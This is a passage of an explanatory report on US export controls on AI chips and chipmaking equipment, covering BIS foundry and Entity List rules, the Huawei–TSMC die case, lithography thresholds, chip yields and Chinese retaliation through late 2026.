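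In October 2023, BIS blacklisted the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Both companies design graphics processors that can run AI models. BIS gave them a special designation, footnote 4, which extends the foreign direct product rule to them by name. As a result, foundries need a license before sending them chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. For other Chinese designers, the controls depended on how powerful the chip was.

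CSET predicted that the red flag had "likely made it significantly more difficult" for Chinese designers to get around the controls.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, the main AI processor of the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and a foreign direct product rule had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

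In 2025 CSIS, citing government officials, wrote that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of them, so that would be enough for about a million processors before assembly losses.

The red flag may not have applied to Huawei's die. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with similar 7-nanometer technology, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. Huawei's die is reportedly about 665 square millimeters, so at the same density it would have roughly 44 billion transistors, below the 50 billion threshold. The test also required high-bandwidth memory, and a foundry that delivers bare dies may not know what memory the customer will add.

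TSMC may have made some of the dies before the red flag took effect in November 2023, so the case is an imperfect test. But TSMC kept supplying Sophgo for most of the following year. A large order for big processor dies from a little-known company whose affiliate mines bitcoin should have prompted questions, regardless of how many transistors the dies had.

BIS first ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, in November 2024. Then, in January 2025, it blacklisted Sophgo and issued a foundry rule that reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data center chip in 3A090.a. There are three main ways to overcome the presumption:

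- The designer is on BIS's list of approved companies, or qualifies as an authorized designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

If the estimate of 44 billion is about right, the new threshold would have covered the Huawei die by a wide margin. More important, the foundry can no longer rely on an unknown customer's description of its own chip. According to Morrison Foerster, in November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome for some designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are.

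### Blacklisted companies and their subsidiaries

BIS has used the Entity List heavily since 2023. In December 2024 it added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. But a listing traditionally covered only the legal entity named, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and order through it.

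On September 29, 2025, BIS closed this gap with what exporters call the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. China objected strongly, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025 as part of a trade truce. The rule was due to apply again from November 10, 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

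### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the present

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced the country groups with the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 close allies and partners, and would have capped how many chips most other countries could import. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

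Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the 2023 provisions, so it was unclear which of them still applied. Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report, discussed whether Chinese companies had used this uncertainty to buy Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In 2026 BIS issued guidance that Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed licenses. A spokesperson said these requirements had "been in place since 2023".

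Under the 2023 policy, Saudi and Emirati companies could expect license approval, but large orders went ahead only after talks between governments. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

The November 2026 rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the license requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS now considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. As of December 2026, an H100 or a more powerful data center chip needs a license in any of these cases:

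- It is going to Macau or a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, other than Israel and Cyprus.
- It is going to one of the five added countries, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or a US parent and the exporter files monthly reports.
- The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chip is going.
- The supplier knows that it will go to a data center above the limit for Chinese and other D:5 customers.

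BIS has begun to use the headquarters test to relax the controls as well as tighten them. An American cloud company can still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license if it stays below the limit for Chinese customers, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license. According to Stan, the Commerce Department has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements.

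## Which chipmaking tools are controlled

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip or order one from a foreign foundry can still try to have it made in China, so the tool rule restricts the equipment a Chinese factory would need. With this rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added machines to the control list, claimed authority over some older Dutch machines, and relaxed several restrictions that had caused problems for American and allied companies.

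### The tool list

In October 2022, BIS put chipmaking tools in their own ECCN, 3B090. A year later it removed that entry and moved nearly all its contents, with additions, into 3B001 (manufacturing equipment) and 3B002 (testing and inspection equipment). BIS expected other governments to adopt the same controls eventually, which would be easier if the tools were listed with similar equipment that many countries already controlled.

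| Step | What the equipment does | Examples of controlled equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy | Grows crystal layers of silicon or silicon germanium | Multi-chamber systems that clean the wafer first and work at 685 °C or below |
| Etching | Removes selected material | Machines that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | Sixteen categories, including cobalt plating and atomic layer deposition of tungsten |
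| Annealing | Heats the wafer to repair defects | Vacuum machines that make copper flow into gaps in the wiring |
| Cleaning | Removes residue and particles | Wet cleaners that treat one wafer at a time and modify its surface as it dries |
| Mask equipment | Makes and checks the stencils for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | Coating machines, protective membranes, inspection machines |

BIS wrote that, with limited exceptions, chipmakers use the added tools only for logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors. The etching entry, for example, covers a step in making the newest transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon. A factory stacks alternating layers of silicon and silicon germanium, then etches away the silicon germanium from the side. At a ratio of 100 to 1, removing 50 nanometers of silicon germanium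 removes no more than half a nanometer of silicon, while a less selective machine would remove more of the sheets.

Copper atoms drift out of a chip's wiring into the surrounding material, and a thin layer of cobalt can block them. Cleaning becomes more important as features shrink because a particle only nanometers across can cause a short circuit.

BIS narrowed parts of the list in response to companies' comments. It dropped a control on machines that deposit very thin cobalt layers after a commenter pointed out that factories used them to make 65-nanometer chips. It also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in several entries, because many older machines can perform an advanced process even though companies bought them for other work.

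### Which factories the controls affect

The new tool controls apply only to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, which include China. BIS added Vietnam and 42 other countries to the chip controls, but a factory in Vietnam could still buy the newly listed tools without a license.

For Macau and Group D:5, BIS presumes denial, with these exceptions:

- It presumes approval if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States or an allied country and no Chinese company owns a majority of it.
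- It also presumes approval if a foreign-made tool outside US control does the same job.
- It decides case by case if the tool will go to a factory that makes only older chips.

The dividing line between older and advanced factories is the "advanced-node" chip, which BIS defined as any of the following:

- logic with non-planar transistors, or at 16/14 nanometers or below;
- NAND memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 or more layers;
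- DRAM, the kind used as working memory, at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less.

If an exporter knows that a factory in China makes such chips, it needs a license to supply any item under US jurisdiction for chip production there, even one not on any control list. If it knows that the customer makes chips but not which kind, it still needs a license for chipmaking equipment and materials. Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of the affected factories. BIS replied that it would add more of them to the Entity List but that the list would never be complete, so exporters had to investigate for themselves.

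BIS applies the test to each building separately, since one site can have both old and new production lines. This keeps the controls off older lines, but a chipmaker could order tools for one building and use them for work in another. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis described a bridge for moving wafers between two buildings at SMIC, China's largest foundry.

### Exceptions for American and allied companies

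The 2022 rule had also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if all the equipment was foreign. *All In*, a Rhodium Group research note on the 2023 rules, describes how Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC rushed overnight in 2022 to get licenses for their Chinese factories.

The tool rule exempts people who work for a company headquartered in the United States or an allied country, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of it. An American engineer at the Dutch toolmaker ASML may therefore service a machine in China, if Dutch law allows it, while an American at a Chinese toolmaker may not. BIS created this exemption to remove the incentive for allied companies to stop hiring Americans.

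Another restriction covers parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools, including tools for older chips. BIS considers this restriction essential, because a Chinese toolmaking industry would make the limits on factories pointless. But American and allied toolmakers also have parts made in China, and the 2022 rule cut off some of their suppliers. BIS gave these toolmakers a temporary general license to ship less sensitive items to those suppliers without applying for individual licenses. It expected only 11 companies to use the general license.

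The temporary license ran to December 31, 2025. The 2023 rule provided no successor, and companies were supposed to use the two years to find suppliers elsewhere or apply for individual licenses. The license covered the making of tools, not chips, although Rhodium Group read its end date as a deadline for the South Korean memory makers and TSMC. The Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China had separate, open-ended permission to receive American equipment. BIS withdrew that permission, also effective December 31, 2025, and replaced it with one-year approvals.

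### The lithography test

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern on the wafer. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use the shortest wavelength, and the Netherlands has never licensed one for export to China. The dispute in 2023 was over the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometer light through a film of water.

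Such a machine has to meet two conditions to fall under the new part of 3B001. The first concerns the smallest feature it can print:

minimum feature size = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a feature size of 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometers. They meet the condition because this is below the 45-nanometer limit. A machine without water immersion has an aperture of about 0.93 and a feature size of 52 nanometers, so it does not meet the condition.

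The second condition is the dedicated chuck overlay, which measures how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Advanced chips have features too close together to print in a single DUV exposure, so the factory splits the pattern into several parts and prints them one after another. This process, called multi-patterning, fails if the parts don't line up.

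Dutch controls announced in June 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less. BIS added machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometers, which included two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. The table shows which government's license ASML needed to supply an advanced logic factory in China. Its overlay figures are approximate.

| Machine | Overlay (nm) | License needed in January 2024 | License needed since September 2024 |
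|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:1980i | 1.6 | US | Dutch |
| NXT:1970i | 2.0 | US | Dutch |

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so BIS needed a legal basis for controlling them. It used the *de minimis* rule, which normally covers foreign-made products with more than 25 percent controlled American content by value (10 percent for a few destinations), and cut the threshold to zero for machines in the 1.50 to 2.4 range. Rhodium Group interpreted the change as covering machines with no American content, but *de minimis* rules apply only to products that contain some. The distinction hardly matters for ASML, because its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes lasers for the machines.

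The zero level applied only if the machine was going to be used to make advanced-node logic chips, so ASML could still sell an NXT:1980i without a US license to a Chinese factory making older chips. The zero level also did not apply if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list.

### How Japan and the Netherlands responded

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking tools in January 2023, and CSIS describes many of the American additions as an attempt to match the controls the other two had since adopted. Japan met the condition for the exemption from the start because it had put immersion lithography and other advanced equipment on its control list for all destinations on July 23, 2023. The Netherlands did not meet it because its list only covered tools up to 1.50 nanometers.

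The two governments settled the difference in September 2024, when the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial outlook. In effect, the Netherlands had accepted the American limit in return for control over the licenses. Unlike the US rule, the Dutch requirement also covered sales to older factories, although the Dutch government could approve those sales.

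### Can China make advanced chips with older machines?

Critics argued that the rule set its threshold in the wrong place. Any experienced chipmaker can reach 16/14 nanometers with DUV machines, and a good one can reach 7. TSMC made 7-nanometer chips without any EUV equipment in 2018 and 2019, and Rhodium Group notes that Apple sold more than 116 million phones with those chips in 2019. Weeks before BIS released the 2023 rules, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC. If Chinese factories already had suitable machines, controls on new ones came too late to stop them from making such chips.

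Rhodium Group replies that AI chips are much harder to make this way than phone chips because they are larger. It compares a phone processor of 98 square millimeters with Nvidia's A100, which measures 826. A wafer holds about 600 of the phone chips but only 66 A100s. If 20 defects on a wafer each ruin a different chip, about 580 phone chips (97 percent) are left, compared with 46 A100s (70 percent).

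The example somewhat exaggerates the loss from 20 defects, since two defects can hit the same die and some land on the unused edge of the wafer. If the defects fall at random, about 79 percent of the A100-sized dies survive. But 20 defects is very optimistic for a wafer that has gone through many rounds of multi-patterning. With 100 random defects, 87 percent of the phone dies work, but only 31 percent of the A100-sized dies do.

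SMIC's results appear to be close to the second case. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI processors had risen from 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. For a die of about 665 square millimeters, the reported size of Huawei's, the earlier yield corresponds to roughly 170 defects per wafer and the later one to roughly 100. The conversion is rough because Huawei can sell a die with a few faulty cores switched off, and the reported yield may include losses in packaging. Still, the figures support Rhodium Group's argument that large dies are a handicap, and they also show that the handicap shrinks quickly with practice.

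Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026. Huawei also had a large stock of dies made by TSMC, so its total does not measure SMIC's ability alone.

Chinese engineers can reduce the handicap further by dividing a processor into smaller dies and joining them in one package, as Rhodium Group expected in 2023. With 100 defects per wafer, about 56 percent of half-sized A100 dies would work, nearly twice the rate for full-sized ones. Engineers can also improve the manufacturing process. In December 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had made a new Huawei phone processor with a process more advanced than its own 7-nanometer process but less dense than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

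The critics were therefore right that the rule could not keep China from making 7-nanometer chips. The rule did make these chips more expensive and slow growth in their production, especially for AI chips, though nobody can separate its effects from those of the older restrictions on EUV.

An EUV machine in China would change this calculation. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a working prototype, which had not yet produced chips. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed one of the company's EUV systems might be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML denied the accusation.

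### Did the controls drive buyers away from American tools?

Many companies told BIS that they agreed with its goals but expected the controls to backfire. They said that if buying American products meant applying for licenses, foreign companies would "design out" American parts and Chinese factories would look for other suppliers. CSIS reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association repeated the warning when the 2023 rules came out.

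BIS accepted part of this. It responded with the temporary license and with a presumption of approval where an equivalent foreign tool exists, since if it refused a license there, the American company would lose the sale and China would not be denied anything. BIS also agreed that its control on parts for Chinese toolmakers was too broad and limited it to items on the Commerce Control List, but it refused to exempt tools for older chips.

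Toolmakers' sales to China rose in the first years, though the companies had feared they would fall. According to CSIS, the American toolmaker Lam Research warned in 2022 that it could lose up to $2.5 billion in revenue. China's share of Lam's revenue then rose from 26 percent in fiscal 2023 to 42 percent in 2024. At Applied Materials, another American toolmaker, it rose from 27 to 37 percent, and at ASML from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. Chinese companies were building many factories for older chips, which the rules mostly did not restrict, and buying machines ahead of further restrictions.

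That boom is compatible with the design-out argument, because replacing a supplier in a chip factory takes years. The Chinese toolmaker Naura increased its revenue by about 35 percent in 2024. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. China had wanted its own tool industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese factories a strong reason to cooperate with that policy.

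ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Much of the decline in China's share reflects demand for AI chips elsewhere, which brought ASML record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said tighter limits on DUV sales would speed up the development of Chinese competitors, a claim ASML has an obvious interest in making.

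### How Beijing retaliated

Before October 2023, China had already barred Micron, an American memory chip maker, from critical infrastructure and begun requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. CSIS thought China would almost certainly react to the new rules but was unlikely to retaliate with similar restrictions, because the US had briefed Chinese officials in advance and China's weak economy needed foreign investors.

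That forecast was accurate for about a year. On October 20, 2023, three days after the rules came out, China announced that it would require export licenses for graphite, which battery makers need. The requirement was inconvenient but far from a ban.

China later became much more aggressive. In December 2024, one day after BIS announced its next round of tool controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, China published export rules for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many electronic components. The rules copied the American *de minimis* method, applying to foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Applications would be reviewed individually if the buyer made logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, a threshold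 nearly copied from the American definition of an advanced chip. In November 2025, China suspended the rules for a year as part of the trade truce.

By then, China could retaliate in kind because it had found materials that American industry could not quickly replace. In November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures, this time over the US rule on data centers that serve Chinese customers, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

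### Tool controls since 2023

In December 2024, BIS added 24 types of equipment and three types of software to the controls. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI processors, and replaced the 18-nanometer test for DRAM with measures of cell size and density. A new foreign direct product rule covered many tools made abroad if they contained chips made with American technology, as nearly all do. The rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. BIS also told exporters to treat a bridge or tunnel between an older factory and an advanced one as a warning sign. The Netherlands extended its own controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

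The November 2026 changes concerned data centers, chip sales and foundries, and Morrison Foerster lists no additions to the tool controls among them. Congress may act next. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they refused, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment.

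The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, as Quell (2026) explains in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. This could matter more than a limit on new sales, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A service ban would therefore affect the machines that Chinese chipmakers stockpiled while they could still buy them. In 2023, BIS deliberately chose not to restrict servicing at older factories.

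The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that the bill went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China. According to news agency reports summarized in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

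Supporters want to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defense bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were moving three export-control measures into that bill, apparently including the MATCH Act. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the chair of the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three such bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval their supporters needed. Congress had not voted on the final text by December 5, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.
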